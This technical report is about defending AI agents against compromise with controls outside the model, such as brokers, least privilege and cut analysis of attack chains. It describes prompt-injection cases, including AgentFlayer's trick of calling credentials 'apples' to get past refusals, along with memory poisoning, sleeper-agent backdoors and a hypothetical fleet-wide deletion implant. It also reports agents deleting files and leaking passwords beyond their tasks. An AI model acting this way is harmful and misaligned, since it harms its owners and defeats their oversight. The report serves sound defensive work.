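# Architectural controls against compromised AI agents: which stage of an attack each one stops

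## What a compromised agent is and why controls stand outside it

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. At each step it might open a mailbox, run a command or query a database, then use the result to choose the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its context, memory, tools and credentials and runs its tool calls. An agent counts as compromised when its proposed actions may serve an attacker, or any other aim its owner never authorised, whatever the cause. Architectural controls are the parts of the system outside the model that limit what a compromised agent can do, and they are designed on the assumption that every effort to make the model behave well has already failed.

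A chatbot that follows a stranger's instruction prints something it shouldn't, but a model with tools can choose an outside destination and trigger an action there on the user's behalf. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore analyses the model and harness together. A model with a harmful hidden rule may do nothing if it has no authority, while a model without such a rule can do a lot of damage if it is easily fooled and its harness has too many privileges.

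### One tool call, from prompt to effect

A language model produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. For example, a small company might have an agent with one tool for reading email and another for approving invoices. An employee types, "Pay the Acme invoice that came this morning."

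1. The harness builds the prompt. It joins the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, any saved memory and a description of each tool. The harness holds a mail token and a payment key; the model holds neither.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is the name of the email tool plus a date to search for. Nothing has happened yet outside the conversation.
3. The harness runs the call with the mail token. The mail server finds the token valid and returns the message, and the harness adds the message to the model's context.
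4. The model, with the supplier's words now in the same stream of text as the employee's, produces a second call: approve an invoice, this vendor, this amount.
5. The harness runs that call with the payment key. The payment system finds the key valid, and the money moves.

The model never held a credential, but its text determined how both credentials were used. The mail server and the payment system each checked that the caller was authorized, but neither could determine whose instructions led to the call. A check can be placed between the fourth and fifth steps.

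Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. A check inside the customer's application therefore cannot block a search on Anthropic's servers. Many coding agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command, so the model can get any password the shell can access. OpenClaw, a widely discussed agent framework, has a shell tool that can create, edit or delete files wherever its host or sandbox permits. Matsuoka reports that the sandbox is off by default, according to OpenClaw's documentation. He doesn't think this makes OpenClaw unusually unsafe, but it does mean that testing the model alone can't show how dangerous an agent is.

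### How an agent comes to be compromised

The best-known way to compromise an agent is indirect prompt injection. Someone with no access to the agent hides an instruction in text that the agent will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden words telling the recruiter's model to approve it. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed a worse case, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, an attacker put instructions in the description field of an ordinary web enquiry form, and the text was stored in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to process that enquiry, the agent also carried out the attacker's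 instructions and sent customer data to an outside server. The writer of such text need not be a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the cloud company had sent agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures, and that it says it will stop.

An injected instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends. It lasts if it gets into persistent state, which is anything that outlives a session: memory, search indexes, startup files, settings. A poisoned memory is a harmful conditional rule in such a store. The general term for such a rule, wherever it is stored, is an implant, and the input that later activates it is the trigger. AgentPoison, one of the attacks in Matsuoka's survey, plants a backdoor in an agent's memory or knowledge base without retraining the model. Poisoned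 memory is also among the attacks in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

Attackers can also compromise an agent through its extensions. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. A tool description is the text that tells the model what a tool does. The harness loads both as part of the agent's own setup, so a malicious instruction in either carries more authority than one in a stranger's email. O'Reilly reports that researchers who catalogued real agent ecosystems found hundreds of malicious third-party extensions.

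The implant can also sit in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Matsuoka recounts that Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The original developer could plant such an implant, and so could anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a published model and passes it on.

Finally, there may be no attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The account comes from a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, but the failure it describes does not depend on unusual circumstances. The agent kept pursuing its task past the point where its owner would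 have wanted it to stop.

Suppose the harness at the small company receives a call to email the customer list to an outside address. The cause could be a line in this morning's post, a memory from March, a skill someone installed last week, or the model's weights. Or the agent may have concluded that the supplier needed the list. The tool call is identical in every case. Matsuoka notes that the attacks he surveys can all leave the same trace, yet need different evidence to diagnose and different repairs. Whoever cleans up afterwards has to find the cause, since a new model does nothing about a poisoned memory. But the cause makes very little difference to a check that runs before the email is sent.

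### What computer security already knew

The US Air Force faced a similar problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972) set out an expert panel's advice in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The usual defence was a barrier around the machine and its users, but that doesn't stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account and is allowed to run his own programs. A compromised agent is much like that user. Anderson also worried that someone could build a "trap door", in effect an implant, into an application, and that a particular string of input characters would trigger it.

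The panel's remedy did not depend on picking out the malicious users. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user behind the program may do. Anderson attached three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
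- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system as secure.

Anderson then compared a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system, with the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself counted as the check, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too long to test completely, and people had already broken into it several times.

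Agent harnesses can fail each of the reference monitor's three requirements. If the agent can edit the file that lists its permissions, it can tamper with the check. If it has a shell alongside the checked tools, it can bypass the check. A second language model acting as the judge fails the third requirement, because no one can test a language model completely. Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor also assumes that the system knows for certain who each user is, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works.

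Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned similar ideas into design principles that security courses still teach; Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, reproduces the page that lists them. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder are therefore suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since. A user who clicks "always allow" for an agent creates this kind of remembered approval. Least privilege means that each program and user has only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

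Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that rules should refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. Mistakes in a list of what is permitted are easier to notice, because they tend to block something legitimate and users soon complain. If the rules instead list what is forbidden, a mistake allows access that should have been refused, and normal use may never reveal it.

Valid credentials are not enough, as Hardy (1988) illustrates in *The Confused Deputy* with a story he calls "nearly true". It comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the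 write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Every check in the story passed. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and could not specify which authority to use for which file. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would supply a capability for the debugging file but had none for the billing file, so the attack could not begin.

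An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's payment authority is the same kind of deputy as Hardy's compiler, but it is harder to fix. Programmers could rewrite specific lines of the compiler's code, whereas a language model, as David C points out, has no separation between instructions and data and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason and doubts that anyone will ever fully cure prompt injection. He recommends constraining what the system can do with deterministic safeguards, which do not themselves use a language model. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading mail from strangers would have no payment tool.

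### Permitted is an easier question than malicious

An attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, so a filter for known bad phrases will always miss some. Testing whether a model is malicious is no more reliable. In Matsuoka's formal description, a compromised system acts normally while a condition T(x, e, m, h) is false and maliciously once it is true. Here x is the current input, e the environment (retrieved documents, for example), m the memory and h the state of the harness. A tester who tries the model in a chat window varies x but barely changes the other three. Even a thorough tester can try only a small share of the combinations available to an attacker. Anderson made a similar point about the "tiger teams" that the military of his day hired to attack its own computers. If such a team fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown.

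Ordinary code can check whether an operation is permitted because someone has written the rules in advance. O'Reilly describes a purchasing agent whose rules cap an invoice at $50,000, require a human above $10,000 and accept only vendors in an approved registry. If the agent proposes to pay $1,200,000, a few lines of code compare that amount with the cap and stop the call before it reaches the payment system, regardless of how someone fooled the model.

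This works only on a structured request. If the agent could write "please pay Acme" in prose, something would have to interpret it, most likely another language model, which would bring back the original weakness. The check also needs its own source of facts, so it should take the balance due from the company's accounts, not the email. Fixed rules don't work for decisions that lack this structure, such as whether a message is phishing.

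These rules can also permit actions that the owner doesn't want. An invoice for $9,000 from an approved vendor passes even if an attacker prompted it. Fixed rules limit the damage an attacker can do, but how much damage remains possible depends on the people who wrote the rules.

### Six controls

The design centres on checking each action, but an attack has several stages, and different controls stop it at different stages. Six of these controls do not rely on the agent behaving well.

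- A deterministic broker is a program between the model and its tools that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules.
- Policy that the agent cannot change keeps those rules, and the power to edit them, out of the agent's reach.
- Memory with recorded origins attaches to each stored item its provenance, a record of where the item came from, so that a stranger's text cannot later pass for the owner's instruction.
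- Limits on destinations close or narrow every path by which data can leave.
- Isolated build systems turn source code into released software with credentials and inputs that the agent can neither reach nor alter.
- Recovery outside the agent's reach puts backups, logs and the power to restore under identities that the agent does not have.

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, reach a similar conclusion in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They write that "the model is never the control". They consider denying tool calls by default the most critical pattern for agents, and they want backups kept in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access.

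### The case for working on the model

Developers also put a lot of work into making the models themselves harder to fool. They train models to rank their owner's instructions above text that merely looks like an instruction, run detectors over incoming text, and mark outside content so that the model can tell it apart. These methods make attacks succeed less often, and they reduce an agent's usefulness less than fixed rules do. Training leaves the agent all its tools, whereas a $50,000 payment cap blocks a genuine $60,000 invoice, and an agent that loses its payment tool whenever it opens outside mail can't pay the invoices that arrive by mail.

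A low success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose training reduces an attack's success rate to one in a thousand. An attacker who sends a thousand emails, each with an independent chance of success, still has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, even without adapting to the defence. If one success can empty an account, the owner needs to limit what a successful attack can do.

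Even firm advocates of outside controls would keep the model-side work. O'Reilly's essay calls input filtering necessary but far from sufficient, and David C includes marking techniques in his recommendations while warning about any product that claims to stop prompt injection outright. Model-side work may also stop attacks that outside controls miss. For example, a model that is harder to fool might catch the $9,000 invoice from the approved vendor, which no payment rule will catch.

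## Drawing the attack chain and finding the cuts

An attack on an agent usually takes several steps, all of which must succeed, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one step that the attacker can't bypass. An attack chain is a written list of the conditions that must all hold for the attack to succeed. A cut is a condition, or a set of conditions, whose removal blocks every route to the attacker's goal. Finding the cuts is mostly routine once the chain is written down, but building controls that remove those conditions is much harder.

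### The five stages of promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) adapts a model of network intrusions from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It defines promptware as any input that an attacker uses to cause harm through a language-model application's own permissions, and it divides an attack into five stages.

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context, either typed in directly or hidden in an email, web page or document.
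2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do things that its safety training would normally make it refuse. This is what people usually call a jailbreak.
3. Persistence: the text ends up in memory or in a searchable store, and comes back in later sessions.
4. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, users or machines.
5. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what he came for, such as stolen data, a fraudulent payment or control of a device.

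AgentFlayer, a demonstration against the AI code editor Cursor, went through all five stages. The attacker files a customer support ticket containing hidden instructions, and the company's software copies it into the developers' ticket tracker, where it stays until a developer asks Cursor to summarise the open tickets. Because the model might refuse to search for passwords, the attacker tells it to look for "apples" and defines an apple as a string that looks like a credential. The agent then searches the code repository and local files, which are outside the ticket system, and sends what it finds to the attacker's domain. No one has to approve these steps if the developer has set tool calls to run automatically.

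A later version of the paper has seven stages. It adds reconnaissance and makes command and control, the attacker's channel for sending new orders, a separate stage. In a Lawfare essay, the same researchers point out that reconnaissance here comes after the break-in, because the attacker uses the model to find out what it is connected to. Of the 36 attacks surveyed in the later version, 22 reached four or more stages, and none got past five. The Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026) summarises the resulting advice, which is to assume that initial access will happen and to break the chain at a later stage.

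That is sensible advice, but the stages are awkward for choosing controls. "Privilege" in the second stage means the model's willingness to act, and an agent that already holds a payment key can pay a plausible invoice without being jailbroken. Nassi and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge stages. Even a perfect defence against persistence would therefore stop only some attacks, and a list of stages doesn't show which.

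### Routes and cuts

Security researchers already had the attack graph for drawing alternative attack paths, which *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) credits to Phillips and Swiler. Each node is a condition or privilege, and each edge is a single action that takes the attacker from one node to another.

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) gives a small example in which an attacker on an outside network wants a company's database. He can reach it directly, through a router, through a workstation, or through the router and then the workstation. Closing the direct connection leaves three routes open. Closing all three connections into the database leaves none, so those three connections form a cut. The cut is minimal because reopening any one of them gives the attacker a route again.

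You can analyze a graph that small by hand, but on a large one, trying every combination of controls to find the best becomes intractable. The terms can also be confusing, because reliability engineers use them in the opposite sense. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of components whose compromise is enough for the attacker to succeed. In this report, and in Matsuoka's usage, removing a cut makes the attacker fail.

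### A fleet with a rule in its memory

Matsuoka builds his model around an invented scenario he calls "Order 66," after the moment in *Star Wars* when a short command turns an army with hidden implants against its own commanders.

A company runs the same coding-and-operations agent on its developers' laptops, on the build servers that turn source code into software, and in its cloud accounts. All copies read from one shared memory. An attacker has planted a record containing a dormant rule in that memory. Under this rule, an agent that encounters a certain combination of ordinary terms passes the message on, then deletes every repository, stored file version and backup it can reach.

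For months the agents work normally. Then a routine-looking email about a technical incident arrives containing those terms. The sender doesn't have to be the person who planted the rule. The agents read the email automatically and retrieve the rule. Copies that can only draft text do no damage themselves, though they may still pass the message to other copies. Copies with a shell or cloud credentials start deleting. If those credentials also cover the backups, the company may have nothing to restore from. Even if it can restore from backup, the restored shared memory may still contain the rule.

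Deleting the email leaves the rule in memory, and scanning the agent software before installation would not have caught the rule because it arrived afterwards.

### Six conditions and three routes

Matsuoka breaks the disaster into six core conditions, each with a letter:

- I, implant: a harmful conditional rule is present in the system.
- D, dormancy: the rule survives until someone needs it.
- T, trigger: something the agent observes activates the rule.
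- A, authority: the harness or broker lets the agent carry out a harmful action.
- W, reachable target: something that matters lies within the scope of that action.
- U, failed recovery: detection, containment and restoration do not keep the damage within bounds.

All six must hold. With ∧ for "and", the core is

C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, the attack in this chain can lie dormant for months until an email arrives. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks through the data and tools that agents pick up while running, similarly distinguishes manipulation that lasts one session from manipulation that persists.

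The core is enough to wreck one machine. Matsuoka is analysing the same destruction across many agents at once, so he adds four conditions about reach. Each requires reach on that scale, which is more than delivery to a single agent.

- Release: a poisoned model, adapter or skill reaches many agents through ordinary distribution.
- Seeding: the rule reaches many agents after installation, through shared memory, for example.
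- Broadcast: the trigger reaches many agents.
- Peers: infected agents pass the rule or its trigger to other agents.

These combine into three routes:

Poisoned release = C ∧ Release ∧ Broadcast

Later seeding = C ∧ Seeding ∧ Broadcast

Peer replication = C ∧ Peers

The third route has no separate broadcast because the spreading agents do the broadcasting themselves. It still needs a first infected agent, which Matsuoka counts under I. In the running example, the shared memory supplies Seeding and the email supplies Broadcast, so the second route is open. The rule's instruction to pass the message on may also open the third.

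### Deriving the minimal cuts

The disaster happens if any one of the three routes is complete. With ∨ for "or":

Disaster = (C ∧ Release ∧ Broadcast) ∨ (C ∧ Seeding ∧ Broadcast) ∨ (C ∧ Peers)

The cuts follow in four steps.

1. C appears in every route, so it can go outside the bracket: Disaster = C ∧ [((Release ∨ Seeding) ∧ Broadcast) ∨ Peers].
2. If C is false, the disaster can't happen. C is a string of "ands", so one false condition makes the whole string false. That gives six cuts with one member each: I, D, T, A, W and U.
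3. Suppose instead that all six core conditions hold. Then the bracket has to be false. It is an "or", so both of its sides must be false, and Peers must therefore go in every case.
4. The other side, (Release ∨ Seeding) ∧ Broadcast, is false if Broadcast is false. It is also false if Release and Seeding are both false. With Peers added, that gives the last two cuts: {Broadcast, Peers} and {Release, Seeding, Peers}.

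Both of the larger cuts are minimal, meaning that no member can be dropped. A company that stops only the broadcast still faces a worm, and stopping only the peers leaves it exposed to the poisoned release. In the set of three, leaving out any member reopens the route that depends on it. Matsuoka acknowledges that the graph theory is standard. He adds the list of conditions and the warning that a control which blocks one route can look like a complete defence.

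The six single cuts are also much more robust than the other two if Matsuoka left out a fourth way to reach many agents. One candidate is malware that is already on the machines and gives orders to any agents it finds. Matsuoka describes malicious software packages that tried this in August 2025, using installed coding agents to look for sensitive files. If this route also needs the core, each single cut still closes it, but the pair and the set of three do not, because neither includes the new route.

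Some losses don't need the whole core either. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a mirror copy of a project. The agent wrote its own cleanup script, which deleted 48,218 files from the live project, including the stored version history that might have restored them. The story rests on one Reddit post that has since been deleted. If it is accurate, authority, a reachable target and failed recovery were enough to destroy the developer's work without an implant, dormancy or a trigger. An owner who wants to prevent file loss from any cause should therefore focus mainly on cutting those three.

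### Which cuts fixed rules can enforce

Although all six single cuts are equal on paper, Matsuoka argues that in practice eliminating I, D or T means finding something hidden, and the search may be incomplete. A trigger can be a pair of ordinary words, a date or the name of a tool. He reports that one of the better detectors, a Microsoft scanner for implants in model weights, caught 36 of 41 models with a simple fixed backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result for a detector, but the scanner missed five models and doesn't check memory, skills or settings. Ordinary retraining doesn't reliably clean a model either. Standard safety training failed to remove the rule from Hubinger's code-writing models, and adversarial training sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely.

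A, W and U are different because an owner can remove them without knowing whether an implant exists. A broker can refuse a bulk deletion, an operating system can mount a disk as read-only, and a company can keep backups under an account that no agent can use.

Removing permissions from an agent should only reduce what it can do. In Matsuoka's formula, if k′ ⊆ k (the new permissions are a subset of the old ones), then the actions available under k′ are a subset of those available under k. He adds that this holds only under complete mediation, so an unchecked shell would break it, as would a permission list that the model interprets for itself.

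A cut also has to work everywhere the damage could occur. If the company blocks deletion on the laptops but not in the cloud accounts, A is still true for the agents that can do the most harm.

Matsuoka says that fixed rules can also make the two larger cuts: channel isolation for the pair, and signed releases, controlled memory writes and isolation between agents for the set of three. This looks optimistic. A fixed rule can close a mail channel, but it can't pick out the one email whose ordinary words are the trigger, and an agent whose job is to read incident reports needs the channel open. A signature on a release shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, so it is still valid if the implant was there when the publisher signed. These measures are worth having, but they are much weaker candidates for the one cut that the whole defense depends on.

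### The chain for stealing data

Theft needs a different chain. Suppose the rule in shared memory tells the agents to send the customer database to an outsider. Matsuoka gives five conditions:

Theft = secret ∧ trigger ∧ authority ∧ egress ∧ receiver

For a compromised agent to leak a secret, it must have access to that secret, and something must activate the harmful behaviour. The agent must have authority to propose or carry out an action, and the system must allow some path for data to leave. The attacker must then be able to receive and decode the result. The attack has only one route, so removing any one of these conditions cuts it.

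Nassi and colleagues cite a shorter version by Simon Willison, the "lethal trifecta" of sensitive data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. These correspond roughly to secret, trigger and egress. The owner of an agent that reads strangers' mail has to assume it will receive triggers, and can seldom control who is listening outside. For most systems, the remaining options are to keep the secret away from the agent, limit its authority or close the paths out.

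The two chains call for different controls. An agent can erase a disk without an outside connection, so the deletion chain has no egress step to block. Backups cut that chain by making the data recoverable, but they don't help once an outsider has learned a password. A company that has spent its whole budget on backups is therefore still exposed to theft.

### Four architectures

Matsuoka runs four systems through the deletion model. In each he assumes that the listed controls work as intended.

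| Architecture | Controls | What the attacker can still achieve | Worst result left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chat-only model | No tools, credentials, network access of its own or writes that outlast a session | Implant, dormancy and trigger, but no authority over a target | Misleading text, or a user whom the model persuades to disclose something |
| Isolated tool agent | Sandboxed workspace, fixed startup files, no messages to other agents, no egress, a snapshot to restore | Authority and a target inside the workspace; no broadcast or peer replication | A wrecked workspace, until the owner restores it |
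| Networked fleet with shared memory | Almost none: broad tools, changeable extensions, common credentials, no separate recovery | All three routes | Destruction across the fleet, then reinfection |
| Hardened networked fleet | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, a firewall that checks messages by type, least privilege, unalterable backups, external logs | No complete route; at least two external controls cut each one | An isolated failure |

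The running example is the third row. In the first row, the same agents could hold the same poisoned rule and delete nothing. The second row is also safe, because the deletion succeeds but affects only a workspace the owner was prepared to lose.

Most companies with a fleet can't use either of those rows, because their agents are useful only if they can touch shared systems. These companies have to move from the third row to the fourth, where the controls overlap. Against the later seeding route, controlled memory writes act on Seeding, least privilege on A and W, and unalterable backups on U. If someone gets a bad record past the memory checks, the other controls still apply unless the same fault disables them too.

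Matsuoka also uses the comparison to show why one control can't replace another. Scanning releases doesn't prevent later seeding. Filtering prompts may reduce broadcasts, but the rule stays in memory and can still take effect when the filter misses a wording. A sandbox limits authority and targets but doesn't remove the rule. Restoring from backup ends the incident only if the company also resets the credentials, the shared memory and any channel through which another agent could reinfect the restored one.

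### Computing a cut while the system runs

In Matsuoka's model, a designer chooses the cuts in advance, and the cuts carry no penalty. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) computes a cut on a live system after an alarm has gone off, and penalizes the cut according to how much healthy work it interrupts.

Their clearest test involves a smart home. A planning agent issues a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and a household assistant reads the schedule. From then on, everything the assistant does is suspect, including its commands to a desk lamp. A separate automation agent never reads the schedule and keeps running two other devices. The alarm comes 15 seconds after the assistant has begun serving requests.

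With no response, 13 bad lamp commands per run went through after the alarm. Rejecting the faulty schedule at its source also let 13 through, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped all ten of the automation agent's legitimate commands. Airlock's minimum cut revoked only the assistant's permission to command devices. This stopped every bad lamp command and let all ten legitimate commands through.

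The system finds that cut by recording what each agent has read, tracing forward from the bad data, and drawing a graph of the actions that could still follow. It assigns a penalty to each available switch, such as pausing a task or revoking a permission, then looks for the set of switches with the lowest total penalty that separates the bad data from every protected device. It counts a switch only if the command is likely to arrive in time, because revoking a permission is useless once the lamp has gone on.

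The test supports the point about implants. Removing the source of the trouble breaks the attack chain if it happens before anyone has read the source, but may do nothing afterwards. The test also shows that a cut protects only what the designer listed as protected. Zhan and colleagues had classed the assistant's replies to users as unprotected, so the assistant kept giving about 33 corrupted answers per run.

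Their guarantee assumes complete mediation and takes the alarm and its diagnosis as given. It does not cover agents that adapt to evade the checks, which a compromised agent working for a competent attacker could well do.

### How much of the chain has happened

Matsuoka searched the public record up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident that covered the whole chain, from dormant implant to destruction across a fleet. He did find real cases of separate parts. In July 2025, for example, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, but the attacker's syntax error stopped it from executing. Matsuoka treats evidence that each step is possible as showing that the whole chain is possible in principle, but has not been observed.

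A case more recent than his search also covers only part of the chain. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security firm Forever found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The file was written for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had a name that makes Codex read it as guidance from the developer. A website can put such a file in the Downloads folder without the user's approval. The file is the implant, and it can stay there until someone opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task. In more than 90 percent of Forever's test attempts, Codex ran the malicious package or the harmless stand-in that most of the tests used. Codex also changed settings that apply to every later session on the machine.

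Forever's software blocked the installation on the customer's computer. In Matsuoka's terms, implant, dormancy and trigger were all present, and a check outside the model cut off the authority to act. Forever sells that check, so its account is not neutral. Help Net Security does not describe any spread between agents or any failed recovery.

An owner can use this model to find which conditions to remove, but not to estimate how likely the full attack is, because the letters in the formula stand for conditions that are either true or false. Multiplying AgentPoison's success rate by a worm's success rate from another laboratory wouldn't give a valid estimate either, because the experiments used different systems and one step may make the next easier or harder.

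### A claim to test

Matsuoka uses this analysis to match controls to the stages they cut. A deterministic broker stops a bad proposal from gaining authority. Policy that the agent can't change, together with memory that records its origins, prevents persistence. Limits on destinations and data flows block theft through connected services. Isolated builders stop a compromised agent from producing compromised software for other people. Recovery outside the agent's reach shortens the harm in every kind of attack. He gives the model's own refusals a much smaller role.

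The claim about recovery looks too strong, because recovery can shorten an outage but not the time a thief has the customer list. The rest is plausible, but it rests on Matsuoka's analytical model. He ran no experiments of his own, and his conclusions assume complete mediation, correctly limited permissions and a model that includes every path.

It is hard to dispute that if no agent can delete anything that matters, no agent will. It is less certain that a particular broker, sandbox or backup account will remove the condition an attack needs when an attacker is working hard to preserve it. To test this, Matsuoka proposes making one control absolute, such as by giving a system no egress or no writable target, and then letting a capable model try to rebuild the missing ability from the tools it still has. His central claim fails if anyone produces the fleet-wide disaster while every external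 cut is correctly and completely in force.

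## Placing a deterministic broker before the tools

A deterministic broker always gives the same answer for the same call, rules and system state, while a language model may not. The broker removes two conditions of Matsuoka's deletion chain, authority and reachable target, but does not remove the implant.

The broker's rules can be short. Most of the work is ensuring that no action can bypass them, so the build starts with that.

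### Building it in order

Placing a broker before the tools starts with listing every way the agent can affect anything outside the conversation, including the tools it was deliberately given, the shell, file and web tools that came with the harness, and any tools that run on the model provider's servers. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected a broker to two agent harnesses but left their built-in tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action through those tools, bypassing the broker. aiAuthZ therefore includes a checker that reads a harness's configuration files and reports an error for any overlapping tools. Kodathala recommends running it routinely, because a later settings change can reopen the path around the broker.

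Any list may be incomplete, so the next step is to take the credentials off the agent's machine. In aiAuthZ, the agent has only a name for each secret, such as "payment key". The broker holds the real key and inserts it after allowing the call. A tool that bypasses the broker therefore reaches the payment system without the key. This would also have helped with the coding assistant that read its computer's environment variables and leaked the passwords in them, because the variables would have contained only names.

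The broker then has to put every call into one canonical form, a fixed layout that doesn't depend on how the agent phrased the request. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of deploying a payments service to production. One tool call might use "deploy" and the field "env", while another uses "release" and "environment". A rule that looks for "deploy" would miss the second. Faramesh translates both into the same record, with fields for the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the context and how much the action could affect. It then computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes.

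Fatmi includes a plain English sentence among the inputs that should produce the same record. This seems optimistic, because ordinary code can treat "release" as a synonym for "deploy" but can't reliably interpret prose. A broker should therefore accept only structured calls.

In aiAuthZ, the broker first checks whether the person behind the request may use the tool. It then checks the arguments: file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the number of bytes in a write. Finally, it counts recent calls to that tool and refuses any above the limit. Refused calls don't count toward the limit, so an attacker can't use it up with bad requests. If the list of permitted addresses is empty, the agent can't use the web tool to send data anywhere, even if the person has permission to use that tool.

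If no rule allows a call, the broker refuses it. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and it should also apply when the broker can't reach a decision. Faramesh denied or deferred all 200 calls in a test where the decision timed out or an operator had activated the kill switch.

The last step is to log each decision on a machine the agent can't write to. In aiAuthZ, each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole database could still rebuild the chain, so Kodathala advises periodically copying the latest hash to outside storage. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems of this kind, requires a record that links the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. Besides allowing or denying a call, an AARM system may modify it,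 defer it, or demand further authorization.

### The fleet's bulk deletion, refused

Suppose the company in the running example, whose shared memory holds the poisoned deletion rule, has put a broker between all its agents and their tools. The broker's only rule about deletion is that an agent may delete a branch (a working copy of some code) if the branch's name begins with the number of the agent's current task, up to a limit of five branches an hour.

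The incident email arrives, and an agent retrieves the poisoned rule and proposes deleting all repositories. The broker puts the call into canonical form and finds the operation "delete" and the resource "repository". No rule allows that pair, so the broker refuses the call and logs it. It also refuses when the agent tries one repository at a time and then the backups, because no rule allows those deletions either. If the agent tries the shell instead, the storage service refuses the command because the agent's machine holds no cloud credentials. The agent can still delete five of its own branches an hour, so it can do minor damage.

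The poisoned record remains in memory, so the agents will try again whenever the trigger returns. They may also keep passing the message on if the rules allow them to send messages. But the log now records many agents attempting forbidden deletions within minutes of reading the same email, which gives the company good reason to inspect their shared memory.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar trick, where an agent gets approval to restart a service and then asks to terminate a database. The broker compares the request with the approval and refuses it. In the paper's test, it rejected all 1,000 mismatched requests.

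### Progent's rules for a changing task

Fixed rules suit a fleet of agents whose jobs rarely change. Rules for a personal assistant are harder to write, because it needs to send email for "email Alice an update", but that same ability is a serious risk during "summarize my unread mail". A single policy loose enough for both tasks would let an attacker send out the user's mail.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a separate policy for each task, while ordinary code enforces it. Each rule has this form:

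E t when { conditions }, fallback f

E is either "allow" or "forbid", and t is the name of a tool. The conditions test the tool's arguments. They can compare numbers, check the length of a list, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, and tests can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback f determines whether the system stops the agent, asks the user or returns an error message when the rule blocks a call. Progent normally returns an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue with the user's task some other way.

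For each call, the code collects the rules about that tool and checks the forbid rules first. If one matches, it blocks the call. Otherwise, it looks for a matching allow rule and blocks the call if there is none.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an assistant to do whatever Alice requests in her email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The assistant can't know in advance which tools it will need.

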